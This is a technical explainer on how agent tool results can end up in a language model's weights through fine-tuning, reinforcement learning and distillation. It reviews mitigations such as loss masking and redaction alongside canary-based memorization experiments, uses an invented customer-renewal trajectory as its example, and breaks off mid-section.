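# Preventing language models from absorbing tool outputs during training: redaction, substitution, regenerated targets, provenance tags and private fine-tuning

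## How tool results reach a model's weights during training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed once training ends. A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a customer database or a code interpreter. The model writes a tool call, and a surrounding program executes it and adds the tool's reply to the model's context, the text the model uses to predict its next token. The context lasts for only one run, so the next run starts with the same weights but without the reply.

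Tool results can reach a model's weights when developers train it on logs of its own or another model's work as an agent, because the logs contain what the tools returned. The trained model has absorbed a tool result if it can produce or act on that information when neither the tool nor the result is available.

Such training is common. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train its models on inputs, outputs, code snippets and associated context from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant, unless they opted out. The change does not apply to Business and Enterprise customers. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains that agent on tokens from live use and produces a new version of the weights every five hours.

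### One agent run, line by line

An invented example will serve throughout. A support agent at a software company has to prepare a contract renewal for a customer, Halden Freight.

| Line | Kind of text | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task | Employee | Prepare the renewal for Halden Freight. Any price above 40,000 needs a manager's approval. |
| 2 | Tool call | Model | Look up "Halden Freight" in the customer database. |
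| 3 | Observation | Database | Contact: r.moen@halden.example. Renewal price: 48,250. |
| 4 | Reasoning | Model | 48,250 is above 40,000, so a manager has to approve this. |
| 5 | Tool call | Model | Escalate "Halden Freight" to a manager, amount 48,250. |
| 6 | Observation | Ticket system | Escalation received. |
| 7 | Final answer | Model | The renewal price for Halden Freight is 48,250. I have sent it to a manager for approval. |

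The table shows a trajectory, which is the stored record of one agent run, with its task, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Lines 3 and 6 are observations, meaning text (or sometimes an image) that a tool returns and the surrounding program inserts into the context. The context keeps all earlier lines, so it still includes the price from line 3 when the model writes line 7.

A developer hopes to use this record to teach the model a procedure for looking up the price, comparing it with the limit and escalating if necessary, but the model also trains on the email address and the figure 48,250. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mixture in the log of a coding agent that repairs a program after a library update. The log contains a reusable debugging strategy among incidental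 metadata and code changes that matter only to that one repository.

### Three ways of training on a trajectory

Supervised fine-tuning takes a finished log and trains a model to write what the log contains. The tokens that training pushes the model to produce are the targets. Everything else is input, which the model conditions on but does not have to predict. For an input x and a target response y, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, give the loss as

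loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

with the sum running over target positions only. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.001, that position adds 6.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.1. Training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the total. Input tokens add nothing to the sum, but as Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, they still affect the predictions and therefore the updates.

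In an agent trajectory, inputs and targets alternate. Training commonly treats lines 2, 4, 5 and 7 as targets and lines 1, 3 and 6 as input. A loss mask, a list with a 0 or a 1 for every token, marks which tokens are targets.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the runs itself. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which imitates the trajectories of another policy (a model viewed as something that chooses actions). Reinforcement learning instead uses the situations that the model's own actions lead to and the feedback it gets there. *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) trains a model in this way to write database queries. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by their standard deviation. In outline, training then makes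 the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. In the Halden Freight example, a run that escalates correctly would get a higher reward than one that sends the quote straight to the customer, and the update would make all the text the model wrote in the better run more likely, including the digits of the price.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its simplest form, described in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a developer collects the teacher's trajectories and fine-tunes the student on them. In this way, one company's model can be trained on logs from another company's model. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares four teachers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, by fine-tuning two smaller Qwen models on the teachers' logs of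 command-line work, which include captured terminal output.

Another form of distillation transfers the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that imitating text conveys only the token the teacher chose, while matching probabilities conveys the probability it gave every alternative. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at one position as −Σ q(a) log π(a), where a runs over the whole vocabulary, q is the teacher's probability for a token and π is the student's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. The teacher may also receive privileged information that the student does not get, such as a reference solution.

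### Four routes into the weights

Tool results reach the weights most directly when the observation itself is a training target. A developer who fine-tunes on the full log without a mask trains the model to write line 3, including the price and email address. Kakkar and colleagues criticize this because it rewards memorizing the database's contents and disturbs the learning signal with tokens that the model didn't generate.

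Others deliberately use observations as targets. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models built to predict what a tool or a computer will return after a given action, so line 3 is the output they should learn to produce. The team trained them on more than 10 million trajectories from its own test environments, public tool-call logs and the development of earlier models.

The more surprising a value is to the model, the more strongly this training pushes the model to predict it. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive that the standard loss's gradient on a target token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. The gradient is close to zero for a token the model could have guessed, and close to its maximum for an account number or the first digits of an unfamiliar price.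 The standard loss therefore acts most strongly on the strings that a data owner would most like to keep out.

A value can also reach the weights when the model repeats it. Lines 4, 5 and 7 all contain 48,250, and all three are targets under the common mask, so the model still trains on the figure even if line 3 is left out of the loss. The weights may not retain it, because a model that has the number in its context can learn to copy it instead of memorizing it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found very weak memorization of secrets that were visible in the input, but potentially strong memorization of secrets that were not.

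Actions also reveal values. If someone deletes every occurrence of 48,250 from the log, the escalation in line 5 and the rule in line 1 still show that Halden Freight pays more than 40,000. If a second log shows the same account passing under a limit of 50,000, the two logs together place the price between 40,000 and 50,000. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes earlier work that relied on this effect. A teacher solved tasks with the help of retrieved hints, and the researchers then fine-tuned students on the teacher's trajectories with the hints removed. The teacher's decisions still reflected the hints, as they would if the hints were confidential.

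The last route is through the teacher's probabilities, which can convey the value even if it never appears in any text the student reads or writes. For example, the teacher might have line 3 in its context while the student has only line 1. The student writes "The renewal price is", the teacher puts almost all its probability on the digits of 48,250, and training moves the student towards that distribution.

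Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested whether something similar leaves a trace. They trained students in mathematics, medical question answering and programming under teachers that could consult a reference answer, and then tried to tell which records had been used in training. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record from outside the training set; 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their attack averaged 0.875 over fifteen students, against 0.614 for the best existing attack on each. This was a strong attacker, which already had the question and the reference answer, could obtain token probabilities, and trained eight comparison models of its own. It learned only that a record was used in training, which is less than recovering an unknown price. Still, the result shows that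 information can leave a trace in a student that never received it.

### Facts, computations and knowledge of the tool

"What the tool supplied" covers three rather different things, and a measure that keeps one of them out may let the others through.

The price of 48,250 is a fact that nothing else in the trajectory implies, so a model without the database can only recall it from its weights or guess. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of arbitrary facts a model can hold in its weights grows at most in proportion to its parameter count. The number of bits needed to store a fact is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it could take. A price below 100,000 therefore takes about 17 bits, or about eight parameters at the rate of 2 bits per parameter that they cite from empirical work. This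 limit matters for storing a large database in weights, but it does not protect Halden Freight, because a model with billions of parameters has room for one more price.

They trained very small models, with at most 600,000 parameters, from scratch to look facts up in an external database. With fewer than about 1,000 facts in the training set, the models memorized the database even though they could query it, and they failed on databases they had not seen before. They learned to depend on the tool only when the training set had more facts than that. Commercial agents are far larger than these models, so the 1,000-fact threshold should not be applied to them. But a model with access to a tool can evidently still memorize the facts the tool provides.

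Now suppose that the database had calculated the price from a fleet of 193 trucks at 250 per truck, and that the task gave both numbers. A model could then learn to do the multiplication itself and get 48,250 without the database. Internalization means absorbing a tool's computation in this way, so that the model can approximate the results unaided. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between computation and information for tools that work on images. Which of the two a zoom tool supplies depends on the image. If the detail it enlarges is still present in the version of the image that the model receives, the tool contributes only computation, and training can in principle replace it. If the model's own preprocessing has removed the detail, the tool supplies information, and no amount of training will let the model recover it from that input.

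A model can also learn how a tool behaves, for example that the customer lookup returns a contact and a price, or that an escalation returns a receipt but no decision. An agent without this knowledge calls its tools badly. But training on observations teaches all three kinds of knowledge together. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists what predicting each kind of output exercises, from factual knowledge for database and file contents to reasoning about code for the output of programming tools. Lu, Lin and colleagues try to teach the behaviour without the strings. Their loss produces only small updates on tokens the model finds improbable, such as IDs, product names and random strings, and stops producing updates on a token once the model predicts it confidently. They designed it to improve the agent, not to keep data secret, and small updates repeated often enough may still leave traces of the strings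 in the weights.

### Who wants to prevent absorption, and who wants it

Privacy is the most obvious reason to keep a model from absorbing facts from tool results. Halden Freight's contact has agreed, at most, to be listed in a customer database. Lu, Patterson and colleagues give a more sensitive hypothetical example, in which a teacher uses confidential clinical annotations to guide a student that sees only the case descriptions. Licensing is another reason, because a supplier that sells individual lookups has reason to object to a model that answers from a stored copy. Facts also go out of date. If the price rises from 48,250 to 51,000 next year, a model that has absorbed the old figure may quote it without calling the database.

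When a tool provides a hazardous ability, the concern is that a model will learn to do the tool's computation itself. A developer might let a model use a program that predicts the toxicity of chemical compounds, under supervision, expecting the model to lose that ability if the program is withdrawn. But if the next model is trained on logs of that work and learns to approximate the program, withdrawing the program will no longer remove the ability. Hiding individual results would do little to prevent this, because a model can learn a function from many examples without retaining any one of them.

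Other developers try to make models absorb tool outputs. Every tool call takes time, lengthens the trajectory and makes the product depend on an outside service that may return errors. Cui and colleagues report that their model runs 3.6 times faster without its image tools than with them, and *SpatialCLI* (2026) describes spatial-reasoning tools that are necessary at first but become optional as training proceeds. Learning to predict observations can also improve an agent's performance. Lu, Lin and colleagues added that objective to ordinary reinforcement learning and raised a small model's success rate on a simulated household benchmark from 70.0 to 77.9 percent; for a larger model the gain was 3 points. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) identifies the expectation behind this line of work, that an agent that predicts better will act better, and sets out to test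 it. To the extent that the expectation is right, keeping all observations out of training sacrifices some performance.

### Where each mitigation acts

The proposed mitigations apply at different points between the agent's run and the finished model. While the agent is still working, the logging system can tag each span of text with its source, so that a later step can find the price in line 7 as well as in line 3. Once the trajectory is stored, a developer can replace every 48,250 with a placeholder such as [PRICE_1] or with an invented price, although an invented price below 40,000 would remove the reason for the escalation. In a more thorough intervention, the teacher writes new reasoning and a new answer from a version of the task without the sensitive content.

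The remaining training-time measures don't change the text. A loss mask, applied when the training program computes the loss, closes the route through line 3 but leaves lines 4, 5 and 7 as they were. Differentially private fine-tuning acts later, on the weight update. It bounds how much adding or removing one unit of data can change the distribution of models that training might produce. A unit may be a record, a trajectory or everything from one user. This method doesn't require anyone to find the price first. Restricting an agent's tools after training controls what it can look up but doesn't change what its weights already hold.

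## Excluding tool results from the training loss

Developers who train on agent trajectories usually leave the tool results out of the loss. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard practice in supervised fine-tuning and argues against it. Applying a loss mask takes almost no extra work, because the input text stays the same and only the token labels change. The other training-time measures are mostly meant to be used on top of a loss mask.

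### The masked loss

Number the tokens of a whole trajectory from the first word of the task to the last word of the final answer, and give each token a label mₜ, which is 1 for a target and 0 for everything else. The masked loss is

loss = − ( Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) / ( Σ mₜ ),

where both sums run over all the tokens. Dividing by the number of targets turns the total into an average, so a trajectory with long tool outputs doesn't get a smaller loss just because most of it is masked.

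Masked tokens remain in the context for every later prediction, so the model can learn to escalate when the database returns a price above 40,000, even though the loss doesn't train it to write the database's reply.

Here is the common mask for the Halden Freight trajectory:

| Line | Kind of text | mₜ | Contains the email address | Contains 48,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task | 0 | No | No |
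| 2 | Tool call | 1 | No | No |
| 3 | Observation | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Reasoning | 1 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Tool call | 1 | No | Yes |
| 6 | Observation | 0 | No | No |
| 7 | Final answer | 1 | No | Yes |

The email address occurs only in line 3, so the mask removes it from the targets altogether. The price remains a target in lines 4, 5 and 7.

A developer could also set the label to 0 for those digits wherever they recur. The developer would have to find each recurrence, and a search for the string "48,250" would miss "just over 48,000". Changing the labels would also remove the model's practice at copying a figure it has looked up into an answer, which is a large part of a support agent's job.

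The same thing happens in real systems. The database agent that Kakkar and colleagues trained has a search tool that finds the exact spelling of a name in the database, which the agent can then use in its query. The mask covers the search results, but the query is a training target because the model wrote it, and it contains the stored value. The mask therefore does not exclude values that the agent copies into its queries. The next section discusses whether the model memorizes a value that it could have copied from its context.

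### Why developers mask tool results

Tool results are usually masked mainly because the model didn't write them, rather than to protect data. In reinforcement learning, the update multiplies each token's log probability by the advantage of the run it belongs to. Without a mask, the update would make the database's reply in line 3 more likely if the run ended well and less likely if it ended badly.

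The method also weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that produced the run. This ratio corrects for the fact that an older version of the model chose the tokens. No version of the model chose the text that a database returned, so that text needs no correction. Kakkar and colleagues compute both the ratio and the loss only where the mask is 1, and they combine this mask with the ordinary one that removes padding and cut-off text.

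They base their other reason, the risk of memorization, on the design of the loss. Their main score, the share of queries that return the right rows, could hardly test this risk, because they used 69 databases for reinforcement learning and 11 different ones for evaluation. Memorizing rows from the training databases would not help a model in the evaluation.

*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to solve competition mathematics by writing and running code. On hard problems, a run averages 24,000 tokens and about 27 tool calls. Training applies the advantage to the model's reasoning and code and masks the interpreter's output. The only reason the paper gives for masking is to have the agent's own actions drive the updates.

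Two groups measured the harm from training without the mask, and their results differ greatly. *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to search the web, with a second language model standing in for the search engine during training. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with and without a mask on the returned documents, then tested on seven question-answering benchmarks. The average share of exactly correct answers was 36.07 percent with the mask and 34.53 percent without it. Without the mask, scores fell by between 1.8 and 2.8 points on five benchmarks and didn't change on the other two. The effect is modest, and it was measured in a single model without error bars.

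When Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the mask on tool results in *Tool-Star*, training collapsed, and the reward of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model quickly fell to −1, the score for output in the wrong format. A well-formed wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one 1, with a bonus of 0.1 if the agent used both search and Python. Their agent can use a search engine, a web browser and a Python interpreter. They note that earlier work with a single tool had found no such collapse, and suggest that feedback from several tools may make training less stable.

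These experiments give developers a good reason to mask tool results during reinforcement learning, regardless of their views on privacy. But the experiments measured task performance, not memorization, so they can't show that masking keeps tool results out of the weights.

### Masking facts from the start

An agent developer applies the mask late in training, after the model has been pre-trained on a large body of text in which every token was a target, including those that state facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) introduced Limited Memory Language Models, which are pre-trained with the mask.

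The pre-training text contains lookups in an external database where it states facts, and the loss excludes the values they return. Suppose a document gives the year Halden Freight was founded. The model is trained to write a request for that year, but the returned year is only input. In ordinary pre-training, an unfamiliar year would produce one of the largest updates in the sentence. Here the large update comes from the request instead, so the model learns to look up the year.

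Zhao and colleagues report that these models are competitive with much larger language models on standard benchmarks. Because the facts sit in a database, they can also be inspected or corrected without retraining the model. This is the most thorough use of a loss mask, since it trains the model to make the lookup while excluding the answer from the loss. However, an agent developer would have to pre-train a new model, and any fact missed when preparing the text would remain an ordinary training target. The method also doesn't stop a model from internalizing a tool's computations.

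Houliston and colleagues make the theoretical case for looking facts up. They distinguish in-weight learning, which stores facts in the model's weights, from in-tool learning, which retrieves them from an external source. The previous section described their limit on the number of facts that fit in the weights. Their other main result is that in-tool learning has no such limit. They construct a small circuit inside a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that lets a model of fixed size recall an unlimited number of facts by querying a tool.

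Memorizing prices takes about eight parameters per price, so a million customers' prices take up about 8 million parameters, and two million customers' prices take up twice as many. A procedure that looks up the customer's name and copies the reply needs the same number of parameters in both cases.

This argument favours lookup for large databases, but the tool gives little protection to small ones, which the models in the same group's experiments memorized anyway. A mask like that of the Limited Memory models removes the direct pressure to store a value regardless of the database's size.

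### What an agent loses by not learning from observations

Zhang and colleagues put the tool results back into the loss and found that some agents improved. They call their method ActObs, and its loss is

loss = − ( Σ log p(action tokens) + λ Σ log p(observation tokens) ) / ( |A| + λ|O| ),

where |A| is the number of tokens the model wrote, |O| is the number of tokens the tools returned, and each probability depends on all the preceding text. The task stays masked. With λ = 0 this is the masked loss above, and with λ = 1, their default, line 3 of the Halden Freight trajectory counts as much per token as line 7.

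Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on 50,000 command-line trajectories generated by DeepSeek-V3.2. About 45 percent of the 0.71 billion tokens are terminal output, so including it in the loss adds roughly 0.3 billion targets. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other tasks, with terminal output excluded from the loss.

The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Pass@k estimates the percentage of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts.

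| Model and fine-tuning loss | pass@1 before reinforcement learning | pass@1 after | pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, observations masked | 4.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| 4B, observations included | 4.4 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| 8B, observations masked | 9.2 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| 8B, observations included | 7.9 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

Before reinforcement learning, training on observations brought no clear benefit, and the 8B model did slightly worse. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model did better at every number of attempts. The 8B model still did worse on a single attempt, but it solved 24 of the tasks at least once, against 21 for its masked counterpart. On 225 code-editing tasks of a kind absent from both training stages, pass@1 rose from 9.7 to 13.9 for the 4B model and from 12.7 to 14.2 for the 8B model.

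The standard errors are about 0.4 points for the 4B scores at pass@1 and about 1.3 for the 8B scores at pass@16, so the gaps of 1.6 and 3.4 points are probably not due only to chance variation between a finished model's attempts. But the standard errors don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

What masking costs therefore depends on how the agent will be used. A company that lets its 8B agent try each task once would, on these figures, do better with the mask. One that can run 16 attempts and check the results automatically would lose something by masking. Intermediate values of λ produced intermediate results in the 8B model:

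| λ | pass@1 after reinforcement learning | pass@8 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| 0.05 | 11.4 | 21.3 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 23.6 |

Part of the explanation is how varied the model's commands remain after reinforcement learning. Both kinds of model were about equally certain of the first few tokens of a command, but the one trained on observations was less certain about the later arguments, options and file paths, so repeated attempts could explore more alternatives. Making the masked model's choices more random at test time didn't have the same effect, changing the scores by at most 0.7 points and solving no additional task.

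Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions in which action targets and tool-output targets push the weights. At the start of fine-tuning these were close, with a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A small step that improved the model's actions would then also have improved its predictions of tool output, even with that output masked from the loss. The similarity fell to nearly zero within 10 to 20 of the 781 steps, so this effect was brief.

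By the end of fine-tuning, the masked models predicted terminal output worse than the original models did, while the models trained on observations predicted it better. A developer who wants to keep knowledge of a tool's behaviour out of a model would welcome that decline, but Zhang and colleagues see it as a possible cause of the masked models' weaker results. The measurement used trajectories held out from training, so it tested general knowledge of how terminals respond. We can't tell from it whether either group of models had memorized a particular password or file name from the training logs.

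Reinforcement learning can also include the observation loss. ECHO, a method by Shrivastava and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues included in their comparison, adds a separate loss for predicting the next observation, with a weight of 0.05, on the model's own runs. The reward doesn't multiply this loss, so it doesn't make the same tool output more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. When training started from masked fine-tuning, the 8B model again became less reliable on a single attempt but solved more tasks over many: it reached 9.6 at pass@1, compared with 12.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 25.8 at pass@16, compared with 23.6. ECHO made almost no difference for the 4B model.

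### Whether the gain depends on the true content

The reason training on observations helps matters to a developer with confidential logs. If an agent improves because it learns what its tools return, masking gives up that improvement. Otherwise, the developer may be able to get the same benefit from harmless text.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* tests this by giving models the wrong observations to predict. The experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In one condition, the model predicts what will happen after an action and earns a reward according to how closely its prediction resembles the true next observation. In a second, the reward compares the prediction with a real observation taken from a different point in the data. In a third, a coin flip decides the reward. A separate language model then judged each trained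 model's predictions on 1,200 new transitions. These are the results when the prompt lists the permitted actions, in percent:

| Training | Prediction accuracy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 |
| True observations | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 |
| Coin flip | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 |

Training on true observations raised pass@1 by 25.8 points. Training on false ones raised it by 23.1 points, although it made the model much worse at predicting what would happen. By that comparison, only about a tenth of the gain depended on correct content. The share is about a quarter when the comparison is with coin-flip rewards, which carried no information but still produced most of the improvement.

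When the prompt didn't list the permitted actions, the model trained on true observations had the lowest pass@1 of the three, at 8.95, compared with 14.52 for mismatched observations and 14.34 for coin flips. The distillation results were similar to those in the first setting. When the prompt listed the actions, a student whose teacher saw the true next observation reached 29.29, and one whose teacher saw a mismatched observation reached 26.69.

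Much of what the models learned seems to have been basic competence at acting in this environment. The untrained model failed to execute any action in 63 percent of its steps and repeated itself in about a quarter of them. When the list was available, training with any of the three kinds of reward reduced failed steps to between 14 and 20 percent and repetition to about 3 percent or less. The trained models also compared alternative actions more often before choosing one.

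ActObs may not work for the same reason. The audit covers rewards for predictions and a form of distillation, whereas ActObs trains directly on the observation tokens, and false observations do more damage there. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the observations in their 8B training data with ones from other trajectories, pass@1 after fine-tuning fell from 7.9 to 3.7. Replacing them with production logs unrelated to the preceding command left it at 7.9. The logs may have been recognizably irrelevant, whereas the shuffled terminal output looked plausible and taught the model false consequences.

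They report these controls only for the stage before reinforcement learning, when true observations hadn't yet brought any benefit either. Continuing with reinforcement learning from the model trained on unrelated logs would settle the matter. If that model also solved more tasks over 16 attempts, a developer could mask every confidential observation and train on public logs instead.

Until someone runs it, a sensible course is to choose λ separately for each tool, since the loss doesn't require a single value. The support company could set λ to 1 for the output of a public software package and to 0 for replies from its customer database. This would keep some of the training signal without using the database's replies as targets.

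Lowering λ equally for all observation tokens gives private values limited protection, because the loss still pulls harder on them than on routine words. The standard loss pulls on an observation token with a strength of λ(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gives it. With λ at 0.05, a private digit with a probability of 0.001 gets a pull of about 0.05. That is ten times the pull of 0.005 on a routine word with a probability of 0.9, which is the kind of word that teaches the model how the tool behaves. Lowering λ weakens both pulls but doesn't change this ratio.

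The clipped observation loss from *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, described in the previous section, changes this balance by keeping updates on improbable tokens small. It looks like a promising compromise between masking and full training on observations, because it also improved the agents that Lu, Lin and colleagues trained. It is still weaker than a mask, which would prevent updates on the price in line 3. The repetitions in later lines would remain full targets under either loss.

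## When a hidden value is memorized and when it is not

A loss mask leaves the price of 48,250 as a target wherever the model repeats it. Whether the model memorizes the price there depends mostly on whether it can predict the figure from the preceding text. If the database's reply is still in the context, the model can copy the price from it. Redacting the price from the reply but not from the answer can increase memorization, because the model can then produce the price only from its weights.

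Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI showed this by planting secrets in fine-tuning data and then trying to extract them from the trained models.

### How the canary experiments work

A canary is a synthetic secret that researchers plant in training data to measure whether a model memorizes it. In the simplest of these experiments, a fictitious employee, Noel Adler, writes a rough email, and the model learns to turn it into a polished one. The target response always ends with a four-digit code assigned to Adler, written 2,8,9,3 so that each digit is a separate token. The input may show the code, replace it with the word "redacted", or give it in encoded form.

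After training, the researchers prompt the model with the same email, with the code hidden, unchanged, or replaced with another one. If the model writes 2,8,9,3 when the code is hidden, it has memorized the code, but if the prompt shows 2893, the model may be copying it.

A model can also have partly learned a code without being able to write it. Exposure detects this by ranking the true code among all the candidates, in order of the probability the model gives them:

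exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r,

where N is the number of candidates and r is the rank of the true code. There are 10,000 four-digit codes, and log₂ 10,000 is 13.29. If the model ranks Adler's code 40th, its exposure is 13.29 − 5.32 = 7.97 bits, and an attacker who tried codes in the model's order would need 40 guesses. A code in first place has the maximum exposure of 13.29. A model that has learned nothing will typically rank the code around 5,000th, which gives an exposure of about 1, so values near 1 are no sign of memorization.

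A model can rank the true code first without writing it. When each canary appeared 16 times in training, one vision-language model (which reads images as well as text) ranked the true code first in 199 of 216 tests but wrote it in only 73. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore report exact recovery separately.

### Visible codes and redacted codes

They repeated the comparison on tasks where fine-tuning makes the model more useful. In Banking77, a model sorts customers' questions to a bank by intent. Each canary adds a customer's name and a four-digit reference number, and the target response repeats both alongside the intent. TAT-QA consists of questions about financial tables, and its canaries also include a reference number. In the third task, vision-language models learn to find buttons and fields on screenshots, and the canaries are instructions to type a longer code shown on the screen,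 such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. The researchers ranked each of these codes against 19,999 decoys, so the maximum exposure was 14.29.

The table gives median exposure when the test prompt hides the code:

| Model and task | Exposure after training with the code visible | Appearances needed to reach the maximum with the code redacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Banking77 | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 16 |
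| Qwen3-14B, TAT-QA | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 4 |

The screenshot model was trained on each visible code 32 times as often as it needed to memorize a redacted one, yet the visible codes' exposure still barely differed from the 1.10 of a model trained without canaries. The visible-code figure for Banking77 comes from a single run with 64 canaries, but the other two rows show the same gap over three repetitions each.

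The replacement test confirms that the models trained on visible codes were copying from the prompt. When the prompt showed a new code, the Banking77 model wrote the new code for every canary, and the screenshot model did so in 91.2 percent of tests. Neither model ever wrote the code from training, though it had produced each one dozens of times during training.

### Why copying displaces memorization

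Suppose the input hides Adler's code. Nothing else in the email helps predict it, so at first a model can at best give each digit a probability of about 0.1. The four digits then add 4 × 2.3 = 9.2 nats (13.3 bits) to the loss. Training can remove this loss only by storing the link between Adler and 2893 in the weights.

If the code is visible, a model that can copy might already give each digit a probability of 0.999. Under the 1 − p rule from Lu, Lin and colleagues, the pull on each digit is then about 0.001, compared with 0.9 when the code is redacted. With these illustrative numbers, 64 visible appearances together pull less than a tenth as hard as one redacted appearance. Real updates depend on much more than this, but the calculation shows why repetition causes so little memorization once the model can copy.

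This is an example of the more general competition between in-weight learning, which stores information in the model's weights, and in-context learning, which applies a general procedure to information in the prompt. The model has to learn to copy too, but, as with looking up a price, one procedure works for any number of customers. Once either method predicts the code well, little error remains to train the other.

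Whether a value is memorized therefore depends on the starting model. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models before any fine-tuning, and both could already copy all 256 new codes into the required format. The researchers suggest that a model trained from scratch might memorize even visible codes, because it would not yet have learned to copy. That would fit the behaviour of the small models that Houliston and colleagues trained from scratch.

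### Values the model has to work out

An input can determine a value without showing it. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote some codes as binary strings, so that 2893 became 00101101001101. They wrote others as chains of fruit names, in which each fruit after the first stood for the last digit of the sum of two neighbouring digits. Models trained on these inputs generally had exposures between those for visible and redacted codes.

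After each canary had appeared 64 times, two Qwen3 models recovered all 64 training codes from their binary strings but none of 256 new codes. They had mostly learned which code went with which training string, and had not learned to decode. An input protects against memorization only to the extent that the model can use it, even if a short program could recover the value from it exactly.

In the screenshot experiments, exposure depended on how the displayed code was transformed. After four appearances, reversing blocks of characters in the code gave an exposure between 1.2 and 1.9. Shifting each letter and digit by four places gave 3.05. Combining a shift with a full reversal of the code's eight-character body gave 8.76, compared with 14.29 for redaction.

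In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how hard the calculation was. They generated files on fictitious job applicants and trained models to produce each applicant's portal number, which is calculated from six details in the file by an unstated rule. The rule had five versions, ranging from a small lookup table to the last four digits of a weighted sum of all six details. The files were identical in every version, and the loss covered only the answer.

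The models learned the easiest rule well enough to apply it to new applicants, and had memorized almost nothing when validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) was lowest. They never learned the other four rules, and when training on those continued, models began to memorize individual numbers. When the prompt contained only the applicant's name and application number, without the file, two of the models reproduced the exact portal numbers of 15 to 20 percent of the training applicants under the second-hardest rule. They reproduced none for applicants outside the training set.

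Agents often transform what their tools return, for example by adding up invoices or converting a price into another currency. These experiments suggest that a model has little need to memorize the answer if it can do the arithmetic reliably. Otherwise, it is trained to output a number it can't derive, and may memorize that number even though the tool result is in its context.

### Redacting the tool result but not the answer

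If a filter removes 48,250 only from the database's reply in the Halden Freight log, the model must write "48,250 is above 40,000" in line 4 without having seen the figure, as with a redacted canary. The escalation in line 5 and the answer in line 7 carry less risk of memorization, because the model can copy the price from line 4.

If the filter also catches lines 4 and 5 and misses only the final answer, the same problem occurs at line 7. After any incomplete redaction, the model has no source for the first occurrence that remains. The canary experiments suggest that leaving the price in every line would have caused less memorization than removing it from all but one. Removing it from every line is better than either, and the next two sections discuss what to put in its place.

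The same problem can arise without a filter when a developer cuts long agent runs into pieces that fit the model's context. If the database's reply falls in one piece and the final answer in the next, the model is again trained to produce the price with no source for it.

Even rare failures may matter. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 applicant files. For 20 of the files, the model had to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text. For the other 1,980, it had to give details that it could read from the file. For comparison, they trained models on the 20 unanswerable examples alone. In each case they stopped training at the lowest validation loss.

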